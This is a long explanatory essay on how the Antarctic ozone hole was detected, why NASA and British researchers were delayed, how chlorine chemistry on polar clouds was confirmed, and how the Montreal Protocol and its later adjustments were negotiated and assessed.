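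Shanklin also wrote to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center, which had a more direct interest in the question. The centre sent the British a list of times when a satellite would pass over their stations. Observers took extra readings at those times and sent them by radio telex to Cambridge, which passed them on. These readings were meant as ground truth, independent on-site measurements used to check a remote instrument. Shanklin got no reply from the centre. He has since called this fortunate, because a prompt answer might have let NASA publish first.

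Even a better-addressed letter would probably not have brought a quick answer, because Goddard had not yet processed that spring's satellite data. Bhartia and McPeters add that satellites had measured values of 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970, so the figure alone would not have surprised anyone. A comparison with Halley's October values from earlier years would have been more alarming, but by their account the letter only called the values low.

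The British did not send Halley's readings to the World Ozone Data Centre, which published other stations' results in volumes called the Redbooks. Shanklin said in 1999 that he still wanted to improve the data before submitting them, because establishing an instrument's calibration at a given date took several more years of readings. This caution might have avoided false trends like the one at Belsk, but it also meant that a NASA scientist in 1984 could look up Halley's ozone for the 1960s but not for the years of the decline. Publishing the readings marked as provisional would have made them available while warning users that they might be revised.

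### Low values at Syowa

The Japanese polar researcher Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Syowa from February 1982 to January 1983. His balloon soundings showed unusually low values in the lower stratosphere, and he presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to a comment by Martin Heimann beneath Schmidt's post, people at the conference told Chubachi to check his instrument's calibration. A Japanese institute's journal also published his results in December 1984, but few ozone researchers noticed.

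Chubachi's results were correct and came before the British paper, but one year of measurements could not show a decline. Syowa's ozone record went back to 1966, but Shanklin describes it as patchy. Around the time of his own analysis, Shanklin looked up the other Antarctic stations' data in the Redbooks. Most stations, including Syowa, showed a plausible spring decrease, but none of their records was nearly as conclusive as Halley's.

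### The satellite's standard profiles

The Nimbus-7 instruments measured scattered sunlight, and a computer program had to work out how much ozone would produce that light. Many arrangements of ozone at different heights produce almost the same light, so if a program works from the light alone, a tiny measurement error can cause a very large error in its answer.

Carleton Mateer had met this problem in 1965 while working with ground instruments, and two years later he and J. V. Dave proposed a solution for satellites. They supplied the program with standard profiles, or typical distributions of ozone with height, built from balloon soundings for the lower levels and ground-based estimates for the higher ones. The program could then look for the total column that best fitted the measured light, assuming the real distribution resembled one of the profiles.

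By 1984 NASA was using 21 standard profiles with ozone columns from 200 to 650 DU. The method works well when the real atmosphere differs only slightly from a standard profile. Results far outside the range were unreliable, so the program flagged them to warn users not to trust them. Schmidt puts the threshold at 180 DU. Flagging such low results was reasonable, because they could come from a failing sensor as easily as from missing ozone. Nobody had measured a profile with so little ozone, and most of the profile data came from places where ozone did not fall that low.

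When NASA scientists later needed to process the flagged readings, they made new profiles by extending the old ones in a straight line. For each layer of the atmosphere, a profile with a 150 DU column follows from the two lowest standard ones:

ozone in layer (150 DU) = 2 × ozone in layer (200 DU) − ozone in layer (250 DU)

If a layer held 55 DU in the 250 DU profile and 40 DU in the 200 DU profile, it would hold 25 DU in the new one. Later balloon soundings showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, where most of the loss was. The total columns were still roughly right, and a modern map of the same day shows the same basic pattern.

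NASA had seen a similar problem before. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls working as a young programmer on data that an earlier satellite, Nimbus-4, had collected in 1970 and 1971. In the winter of 1978 he plotted where the program had failed to produce a usable result. One of about eight kinds of failure was an ozone value below a lower limit, which he believes was 200 DU. These low-value failures were mostly over Antarctica. When he showed the plots at the weekly team meeting, the senior scientists discussed them for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

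Kleespies thinks the plot was an early sign that ozone was being destroyed. This is doubtful, because Halley's October values were still normal in 1970 and 1971, and the natural springtime low inside the vortex could have produced some values near the limit. But the plot did show that the program worked worst over Antarctica. If the team had then obtained balloon soundings there and added lower profiles, the program could have handled the data from 1983. Schmidt writes that no observation before 1983 had been below 200 DU. If Kleespies is right about the limit, that is partly because the earlier processing treated such results as failures.

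### Wrong readings from the South Pole

NASA's Ozone Processing Team at Goddard was almost nine months behind because its computers were slow and it had no digital links for moving the data. Accounts differ about when the team reached the readings for October 1983. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, say June 1984; Norton's interview with Shanklin mentions July; and Schmidt says August.

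The team noticed a large increase in flagged readings over Antarctica. It first suspected the instrument, which was designed to last one year and had been in orbit for more than five. It soon ruled this out because values outside the vortex looked normal, and a failing sensor should have produced errors there too. The team then searched the Redbooks for ground measurements to check against the satellite data, and found readings from the Dobson instrument at the American South Pole station.

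The South Pole station had measured ozone since 1961, and NASA had long relied on it for checking satellites. Its values for October 1983 were around 300 DU, which was normal for the season but about twice the satellite's values. The satellite's values were correct. The station's staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument from October to December that year, according to Schmidt, and the group responsible withdrew the readings in 1986. A comparison with several stations would probably have exposed the mistake, but the South Pole data were the only Antarctic ozone readings the public could get promptly.

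Ozone is also difficult to measure at the South Pole in early spring. In mid-October the sun there is only about 8 degrees above the horizon, so its light passes through about six times as much ozone as it would from directly overhead. At Halley, the ratio at noon on 16 October is 2.5, according to the British Antarctic Survey. Halley was therefore the better check in October, and its readings were also the correct ones.

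In October 1984 the South Pole staff sent their new readings directly to Goddard, and these agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference in Prague the following August. The South Pole record, once corrected, showed the same decline. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986), in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, estimated that ozone had fallen by roughly 20 percent since the mid-1960s, most of all in October and November.

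### Did a computer throw the hole away?

In the popular version of the story, NASA had programmed its computer to ignore unusually low values, so nobody there knew about the hole until the British paper prompted them to recheck the data. The Lawrence Hall of Science tells schoolchildren that the computer ignored readings outside the expected range. Schmidt says he had often repeated the story before he tried to find a source for it.

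The program flagged the low values but did not delete them, and the team saw the problem before the British paper existed. Bhartia and McPeters say that the staff found it within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. They have an interest in defending their team, and Schmidt, who works for NASA, relies partly on their statements. The best evidence is therefore the December 1984 summary for the Prague conference. The British sent their paper to *Nature* around Christmas, so NASA could hardly have learned of it from the journal's reviewers before writing the summary.

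Farman remembered events differently. The British Library interviewed him in 2010 and 2011, according to BAS Club's *Marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole*, and a reader quoted parts of the transcript beneath Schmidt's post. Farman said that NASA's program had flagged about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody had been told, because someone had forgotten to make the program report how much it was rejecting. He thought it mad to spend millions on a satellite and not pay one person to look at the data, though he acknowledged that NASA had kept it.

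Farman was probably wrong that nobody noticed the flags on the October 1983 data. He was not at Goddard, and he was speaking about 25 years later. Kleespies's recollection suggests that the team reviewed failed readings, at least in 1978. Farman also said that NASA knew about the loss by January 1985, which fits Bhartia and McPeters's account better than the popular story.

His criticism is more persuasive for earlier years. In *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012), by NASA's Kathryn Hansen, Bhartia said that the 1981 data contained hints of the hole and that it was clear by 1983. Norton was puzzled that NASA had not identified it before the summer of 1984, and Shanklin suggested that nobody had looked at the data with that question in mind. In his essay, Shanklin blames the delay partly on NASA's failure to look at rejected readings, partly on its neglect of his letter, and partly on the poor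 computer graphics of the time. Counting the flagged readings for each region every month, and comparing the count with the same month in earlier years, would have taken almost no effort and might have revealed the change a year or two sooner.

### The British paper of May 1985

Farman and colleagues reported that spring ozone over Halley had fallen considerably while the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed. Their record began in 1957, and October 1983 was the first October at Halley below 200 DU, about a third less than normal. A year after their report, *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, summarized the data as a smooth decline that began in about 1975, occurred only in spring, and had lowered ozone by about 30 percent.

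To try to rule out an obvious alternative explanation, that winds were bringing in air with less ozone, Farman pointed out that winds and temperatures measured by balloon had not shifted while the ozone fell. This was weaker evidence than the ozone record. Shanklin described the temperature data as messy, and a change of balloon instruments made it hard to tell whether a small shift was real.

Farman and colleagues proposed chlorine as the cause of the ozone loss. They suggested that the extreme cold from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine, mainly because chlorine changes the balance between two nitrogen oxides, NO₂ and NO. They added that the way ultraviolet light varies with height near the pole could help explain the loss. Later work showed that they were right about chlorine and cold but had missed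 the reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

Their graph plotted ozone together with the concentration of CFCs, with the CFC axis upside down so that both curves fell together. Shanklin told Norton that the authors had adjusted the axes to make the curves match and perhaps should not have. Any two quantities that change steadily can be made to match in this way, so the graph was weak evidence that one caused the other. The ozone measurements did not depend on the graph.

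### The map shown in Prague

The British paper could not show how large an area was affected. At the Prague conference in August 1985, Bhartia presented a satellite map showing that the ozone loss covered all of Antarctica on 1 October 1983. Another slide compared 3 October 1983 with the same date four years earlier. Ozone had fallen greatly over Antarctica but had not visibly changed at lower latitudes, which contradicted the models' prediction of a small global decline. In the two days between the 1983 maps, the hole had also rotated and spread to the tip of South America.

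The Nimbus-7 satellite had been in orbit only since late 1978, so its record was too short to establish normal ozone levels. Halley had about two decades of readings from before the decline, and the satellite measurements showed how large an area the decline covered. The two used different methods and calibration, so an error in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

A few days after the Prague conference, the results attracted much more attention at a meeting of ozone researchers in Salzburg. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who had warned about CFCs, borrowed a copy of the map from Donald Heath, the NASA scientist in charge of one of the instruments, and gave it to *The New York Times*, which published it on 7 November 1985. NASA's first full journal paper on the satellite trends appeared in August 1986.

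### How long the delay was

Twenty-two months passed between the low satellite readings of October 1983 and the Prague conference. The table breaks down that period and gives a range where accounts disagree.

| Period | What held up the result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June or August 1984 | Slow data processing | 8–10 months |
| June or August to October 1984 | Wrong readings from the South Pole | 2–4 months |
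| October to December 1984 | Checking and writing the summary | 2 months |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | Waiting for the conference | 8 months |

According to Bhartia and McPeters, the quality flags delayed the finding by only days. Waiting for the conference caused about as much delay as the slow processing, though people seldom mention it. A short paper sent to a journal in December 1984 might have appeared in May 1985, as the British paper did.

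Estimating the delay at Halley requires a guess at how soon anyone could have been confident of a decline. Weatherhead and colleagues' formula applies to monthly data, but the same reasoning works for one October value a year. Twenty earlier Octobers had already fixed the normal level, so the number of years needed to detect a fall is roughly

n = (3.3 × √3 × σ / ω)^(2/3)

where σ is the scatter of October values from year to year and ω is the yearly loss, both in percent. With a loss of 3 percent a year and an assumed scatter of 5 percent, n is 4.5 years. With a scatter of 10 percent it is about 7 years. If the decline began in 1976, a group that kept its calculations up to date could therefore have been confident between about 1980 and 1983. Shanklin wrote his draft in November 1984, so the backlog and the group's doubts about October probably cost one to four years. The calculation is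 slightly generous, because it assumes that the group knew when the decline had started.

Scientists' expectations were the main cause of the delay, because they made the other problems harder to notice. Farman's group had low October values but thought October was the wrong month to look for a trend. NASA's scientists might have questioned the South Pole readings sooner if a 50 percent loss had seemed possible. Slow data processing at Halley and Goddard was the next most important cause. The South Pole error contributed less to the delay than its prominence in NASA's account suggests, and it mattered only because Halley's readings were not in the Redbooks.

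The British discovery may have sped up the Montreal Protocol by less than some people think. UKRI cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later without it. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the ozone loss soon enough to have a similar effect on the negotiations. His view is more convincing, because NASA had already arranged to present its results three months after the British paper appeared. However, scientists might have doubted a satellite map with no long record behind it, and could have needed another spring or two to settle that doubt.

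## From the cause of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

When the British paper appeared in May 1985, chemists had been warning about CFCs for eleven years. Governments had adopted a treaty on the ozone layer two months earlier, but it did not require any cuts in CFCs. Nobody could yet explain a loss as large as the one at Halley, and scientists disagreed about its cause for the next two years.

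### What scientists knew before 1985

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, made the first measurements of CFCs in the open air. He had invented a detector for gases whose molecules easily capture electrons, and it could find a few parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11, which manufacturers used in spray cans and foams. In 1971 and 1972 he and his colleagues took the detector by ship from Britain to Antarctica and back, and found the gas all along the route. Lovelock thought the gas might help meteorologists trace the movement of air. In their 1973 paper in *Nature*, he and his colleagues wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard.

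One ppt of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles, or about 24,300 tonnes, so 60 ppt, a typical level at the time, is about 1.5 million tonnes. That was most of the CFC-11 that manufacturers had ever released, so very little of it could have broken down.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these measurements in 1972. The next year he and a younger colleague, Mario Molina, set out to learn what eventually happens to the gas. They concluded that only the ultraviolet light of the stratosphere would destroy it. In *Nature* in June 1974 they estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years and could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. A gas stops accumulating when the amount destroyed each year equals the amount released, so

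eventual level = yearly emissions × average lifetime

In the early 1970s manufacturers made about 300,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, enough to add 12 ppt to the atmosphere annually if all of it were released. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, so continued releases at that rate would eventually raise its level to about 600 ppt, ten times the level in the example above.

Molina and Rowland then worked out what the released chlorine would do:

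Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). A free oxygen atom turns the chlorine monoxide back into chlorine, which is how one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. But the second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only in the upper stratosphere, so models predicted the largest losses about 40 kilometres up.

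The prediction depended on laboratory measurements of many reactions and changed whenever chemists revised them. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global ozone loss at about 7 percent in 1976, over 16 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans around the end of the 1970s. Other uses of CFCs kept growing.

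Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. Its members promise to cooperate in research and systematic observation, exchange information, and take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but no article sets a limit on any gas. An annex lists what they should study and measure, including ozone, ultraviolet radiation and the gases that affect ozone.

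Negotiators had tried to agree on a protocol to control CFCs. The countries that had banned CFC spray cans wanted everyone else to do the same, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which its own factories would have met easily. They settled for the Vienna Convention and a resolution that asked the UN Environment Programme to arrange talks on a protocol, to be ready by 1987 if possible. The convention required countries to monitor the ozone layer but provided no money for it. Dulguerov and colleagues date its fund for research and observation to 2003, and contributions are voluntary.

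### Three explanations for the hole

Farman's group blamed chlorine, but the reactions Molina and Rowland had described could not be responsible, because there are hardly any free oxygen atoms between 12 and 21 kilometres, where most of the ozone had disappeared. According to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?*, two other explanations were still credible in November 1985.

Some meteorologists thought that air movements caused the ozone hole. The lower atmosphere contains little ozone, so if air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring, it would have replaced ozone-rich air with ozone-poor air without destroying any ozone. Meteorologists already knew that winds cause most short-term changes in ozone, which made this explanation more plausible.

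Others attributed the hole to solar activity. Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan argued in 1986 that the strong solar maximum around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and that these had sunk into the polar stratosphere and destroyed ozone there. If they were right, the hole should have begun to close once the sun became less active.

The explanations led to different predictions about other gases in the vortex. Nitrous oxide is especially useful for testing the second explanation. It comes from the ground and breaks down only in the stratosphere, so its level falls with height, and air that has risen from below should contain a lot of it.

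| Explanation | Chlorine monoxide | Nitrogen oxides | Nitrous oxide | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Very high | Low | No increase | Loss grows with chlorine |
| Rising air | Normal | Roughly normal | High | Loss depends on the winds |
| Solar cycle | Normal | High | No increase | Hole shrinks after about 1986 |

Low ozone was common to all three explanations, so even a perfect ozone record from Halley could not have decided between them.

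### Chlorine chemistry on polar clouds

For chlorine to explain the ozone hole, it had to destroy ozone quickly without free oxygen atoms. Susan Solomon, a chemist at NOAA, and three colleagues, including Rowland, proposed how it could in a *Nature* paper in June 1986.

Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally locked up in two gases that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The two hardly react with each other in clear air. Solomon and her colleagues proposed that they react on the particles of polar clouds, which are far more common over Antarctica than anywhere else:

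HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle and the chlorine gas escapes. This can happen throughout the dark winter without any loss of ozone. When the sun returns, even weak light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, and each atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form chlorine monoxide.

The chlorine atoms then have to be freed again. Solomon and her colleagues suggested a route that involves hydrogen compounds. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina reported laboratory evidence for a faster one, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine and sunlight breaks up the pair:

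ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Together with chlorine's reaction with ozone, these reactions turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules, and both chlorine atoms are released to react again. The process needs sunlight and cold but no free oxygen atoms, so it works at the height where the ozone disappeared.

The pairing reaction also helps explain why the hole appeared so quickly. Because two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, the rate of ozone loss depends on the square of chlorine monoxide's concentration. If the concentration increases by 50 percent, the loss becomes 2.25 times as fast. Ozone loss therefore grew faster than chlorine, which had been building up steadily for decades.

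Nitrogen dioxide would normally stop the process by combining with chlorine monoxide to form chlorine nitrate again. But the clouds have already removed much of the reactive nitrogen from the air as nitric acid, and the larger particles fall and take it with them. The chlorine therefore stays active for weeks, until the air warms and the vortex breaks up. Solomon and her colleagues pointed out that low levels of nitrogen dioxide and nitric acid over Antarctica fitted their proposal. The solar explanation, by contrast, required high levels.

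In August 1986 Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo, the main American station in Antarctica. Her group analysed light from the sky and the moon to measure the gases overhead. They found very little nitrogen dioxide and far more chlorine dioxide than normal chemistry would produce. Chlorine dioxide is a by-product of active chlorine, and other instruments at the station detected chlorine monoxide itself. These results were strong evidence against the solar explanation, but the ground-based instruments measured the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they could not show whether the active chlorine was in the same air that was losing ozone.

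### The aircraft campaign of 1987

To find out, NASA and its partners organised the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, with about 150 scientists and support staff based in Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of Chile. They used two aircraft. The ER-2, a single-pilot research version of the U-2 spy plane, flew through the ozone layer at about 18 kilometres. It made 12 flights to about 72 degrees south between 17 August and 22 September. The DC-8, a converted airliner, flew underneath with dozens of scientists and measured the ozone, clouds and gases above it. It made 13 flights, the last at the end of September.

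The most important instrument on the ER-2 was the chlorine monoxide detector that James Anderson's group at Harvard built. Chlorine monoxide is hard to detect directly, so the instrument drew in a fast stream of air and added nitric oxide. The nitric oxide removed the oxygen atom from each chlorine monoxide molecule it reacted with, leaving a single chlorine atom. A lamp made the chlorine atoms glow at a wavelength of about 119 nanometres, and a sensor measured the glow. The instrument switched the nitric oxide on and off to separate the signal from the background. Other instruments on the same aircraft measured ozone, nitrous oxide, water and nitrogen compounds, so the readings all came from the same air at almost the same time.

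On 23 August the ER-2 crossed the edge of the vortex and found a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide, but ozone was still about the same inside as outside. On 16 September chlorine monoxide rose again at the edge, to about 1 part per billion, at least a hundred times the normal level, and ozone fell at the same place from about 2.5 parts per million to about 1. The two curves mirrored each other even in small details, with slightly more ozone in pockets that had slightly less chlorine monoxide.

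The match between active chlorine and ozone loss at the edge of the vortex could not prove much alone. The air inside differs from the air outside in many ways, so almost anything that changes at the edge will correlate with ozone. The order of events was better evidence, because active chlorine was present in August, before the ozone disappeared.

Chemists could also check whether the reactions were fast enough to explain the ozone loss. Laboratory measurements of the pairing reaction imply that 1 part per billion of chlorine monoxide destroys very roughly 1 to 2 percent of the original ozone a day, or between a quarter and a half over the 24 days between the two flights. The observed loss was about 60 percent, so chlorine monoxide pairs could explain much of it. Reactions between chlorine monoxide and bromine monoxide, which are also fast, account for a good part of the rest.

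The nitrous oxide readings were strong evidence against the explanation that rising air had caused the hole. The vortex contained less nitrous oxide than the air outside, which means that its air had come down from above. Air from above would normally have brought more ozone with it. Nitrogen oxides were also scarce, which the chlorine explanation required and which contradicted the solar explanation. The 1987 hole was the deepest until then, although solar activity had passed its minimum the year before. Schmidt calls the campaign's evidence for chlorine definitive. Weather still mattered, since the cold and isolation of the vortex make the chemistry possible, but changes in the weather had not caused the ozone decline.

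### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

Delegates from 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987, the same day as the second of those two flights.

| Date | Science | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland's prediction | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British paper on Halley | |
| June 1986 | Solomon's proposal about clouds | |
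| December 1986 | | Formal talks on a protocol begin |
| 17 August 1987 | First ER-2 flight over Antarctica | |
| 16 September 1987 | Flight showing opposite curves | Montreal Protocol signed |
| 30 September 1987 | First findings of the campaign released | |
| March 1988 | Trends panel summary | |
| January 1989 | | Protocol takes effect |

So proof that CFCs caused the hole cannot have led to the Protocol. It is harder to tell whether the hole itself did, when it was alarming but still unexplained.

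Bhartia and McPeters think the ozone hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, because plans to phase out CFCs were older. They believe its main effect was to make the public and governments accept what the treaty required of a multi-billion-dollar industry. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, makes at least as strong a claim in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). By his account, the negotiators did not discuss Antarctica, because scientists had not yet agreed on the cause of the hole, and relied instead on models of the global ozone layer. Benedick was proud that the treaty was signed before there was proof, so he had some reason to understate the hole's influence.

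But other evidence supports him. The resolution adopted in Vienna, two months before the British paper, had already named 1987 as the target for a protocol. In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare the effects of different controls on the global ozone layer. In his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Edward Parson gives much of the credit to a large international assessment published in 1986. Before it, each government could cite whichever national report suited it.

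The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole changed the mood of the talks even though negotiators had formally set it aside. After November 1985 the delegates had all seen the map of the hole in newspapers. It was easier to argue for caution when the models had just failed to predict such a large loss of ozone.

The text of the Protocol supports Benedick more than Litfin. It froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Halons were only to be frozen, and developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Nobody who wanted to close the hole would have chosen these numbers. In the late 1980s manufacturers released about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, or 14.4 ppt, and the air held about 230 ppt. With a lifetime of 50 years, half of those emissions would still lead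 to

7.2 ppt a year × 50 years = 360 ppt

Just keeping the level at 230 ppt would have required a cut of about two-thirds, and the hole had opened at a far lower level. The Protocol was a reasonable response to the problem in the models, a slow global ozone loss of uncertain size.

Litfin is probably right that the ozone hole made agreement easier. It may also have helped negotiators agree on a 50 percent cut, since the European Community had begun by offering much less. Events after 1987, once scientists had explained the hole, are stronger evidence of its influence.

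### Assessments and adjustments

The Protocol's negotiators expected the science to change, and they included two articles that let the controls change with it. Article 6 requires the members to assess the control measures in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts. Article 2 allows them to adjust the controls on any substance already covered. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it meets conditions meant to protect major groups of users. Six months after notification, an adjustment binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

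The first cycle began before the Protocol had taken effect. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel published the summary of its reanalysis, which confirmed losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica and concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the hole. Earlier that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told three US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic reduction. Nine days after the panel's summary, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had also been working on substitutes, so the report was probably not its only reason.

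In 1989 the expert panels prepared the first assessment under Article 6 of the Protocol. The scientific panel found that atmospheric chlorine would keep rising to several times its natural level even with full compliance. To get rid of the hole, chlorine would have to fall to about 2 parts per billion, its level before the hole appeared. That meant completely phasing out CFCs and halons, along with two solvents the Protocol had left out, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

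The members adopted both kinds of change in London in June 1990. An adjustment turned the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. It became binding on all members in March 1991, three years after the panel's summary. An amendment added the two solvents and created the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the transition. It took effect only in August 1992, after enough countries had ratified it. The next assessment found further losses, and the members brought the dates forward again in Copenhagen in 1992.

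| Substance | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | 50% cut from 1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |

These dates apply to developed countries, and some essential uses were exempt. Without the London changes, the Protocol would have slowed the growth of the hole but probably could not have ended it.

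Dulguerov and colleagues say the Protocol now covers nearly 100 substances, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. At the meeting in November 2026 the members agreed on 695 million US dollars for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Of this, 360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds.

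Each assessment follows a fixed timetable. For the 2026 edition, NOAA's schedule had second drafts due at the end of January and outside review in late April. Journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June, and the panel met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary. The June deadline limits the assessment to peer-reviewed research, but it also means that the 2026 ozone hole came too late to be covered properly.

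Between assessments, the panel's chairs can bring new problems to the members' meetings, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains. The members don't have to act on them. One current problem is feedstocks, ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. The Protocol exempts them because the factory should use them up. The 2022 assessment found that more feedstock was escaping than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). In November 2025 the members postponed a decision on feedstocks, as IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records. The cycle that ended in London took three years to get from the trends summary to binding controls, while this one has already taken longer and has produced no controls.

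### When the ozone layer should recover

The executive summary of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's page for the assessment. The last full set of projections is therefore from 2022, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats it. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

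The 2022 assessment gave a range from 2049 to 2077 for the return of Antarctic ozone to its 1980 level. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how greenhouse gases will change the stratosphere. The 1980 baseline is a convention. Ozone over Halley was already declining by then, so a return to that level would still leave the layer slightly thinner than it was before the decline began.

Estimated recovery dates have changed before. In August 2006, a press release listed by the Ozone Secretariat announced that recovery would come later than scientists had thought. The new assessment put Antarctic recovery at about 2065, some 15 years later than the previous estimate, partly because old refrigerators, foams and other equipment held more CFCs than expected and would go on leaking them for years.

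Feedstocks could cause a similar delay. SciTechDaily reports a 2026 study in which Stefan Reimann and colleagues compared three scenarios. Ozone would recover in 2073 if leaks continue at the present rate, by 2066 if factories cut them to 0.5 percent of the feedstock they use, and by 2065 if they stop them. A seven-year delay is well within the range of the 2022 projections, but it would be avoidable, whereas much of the range comes from things the treaty's members do not control. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) adds space debris as another threat and puts the possible delay at up to a decade.

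There is no sign yet that the expected recovery date has changed dramatically, but NOAA's November 2026 forecast of recovery later this century is too vague to show a change of a few years. Newman points out that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, as expected when there is less chlorine to destroy ozone. According to WMO, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

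### Why the Keeling curve did not lead to similar controls

By 1987 the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa was almost 30 years old and clearer than any ozone record. Governments also copied the design of the ozone treaty for the UN climate convention of 1992, which began with general promises, research and observation, and left binding cuts to a later protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions by about 5 percent on average, but the United States never ratified it. So neither the quality of the measurements nor the treaty design can be the main reason the ozone and climate agreements had different results.

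Part of the explanation is that the Halley record shows the damage itself, whereas the Keeling curve shows only the amount of a gas that causes damage. The Keeling curve's counterpart for ozone is Lovelock's record of CFCs, which, with Molina and Rowland's theory, led to bans on spray cans in a few countries and to a convention that set no limits. For carbon dioxide, scientists had to separate the warming from natural climate variation, which they did convincingly only from the 1990s on.

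The difference in cost matters more. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs and could earn money from the substitutes, whereas carbon dioxide comes from the fuels that supplied most of the world's energy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates of the two protocols' costs and benefits for the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring over $3,500 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The benefits would have been over $1,300 billion even if the United States had acted alone. For the Kyoto Protocol, the estimates he cites are about $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits.

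These figures deserve some scepticism, because the ozone estimate counts benefits to people born many decades later and the climate estimate comes from an early model that probably put the damage too low. But even a much higher estimate of climate damage would not have given the United States a reason to cut its emissions alone, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others, whereas a rich country with many fair-skinned people had little reason to wait before cutting CFCs.

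Countries accepted this problem in the Paris Agreement of 2015. They set their own targets and review their collective progress every five years, a regular assessment like the Montreal Protocol's. But a majority cannot tighten another country's target the way the London meeting could tighten the limit on CFCs.

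## Checking reported emissions against the air

The Montreal Protocol controls countries' production and use of certain chemicals, and each country reports its own figures to the Ozone Secretariat every year. Researchers make a bottom-up estimate of emissions by adding up reported production and use and allowing for leaks from existing equipment. They make a top-down estimate by measuring the concentration of a gas in the air and calculating how much people must have released to produce it.

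According to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), 194 of the treaty's 198 members had reported their data for 2024 by the end of October 2025. The other four, Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe, were in breach of the treaty until they reported. This procedure detects missing reports much more easily than false ones. A government cannot report production that it does not know about, and the owner of an illegal factory has good reason to hide it.

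### From concentrations to emissions

The amount of a gas in the atmosphere grows by what people emit and shrinks by what the atmosphere destroys. If the gas lasts 50 years on average, about a fiftieth of it disappears each year. Therefore

emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount / lifetime

The atmosphere held about 230 parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 in 2017, and the level had been falling by 1.0 ppt a year. With a lifetime of 52 years, emissions were

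−1.0 + 230 / 52 = −1.0 + 4.4 = 3.4 ppt a year

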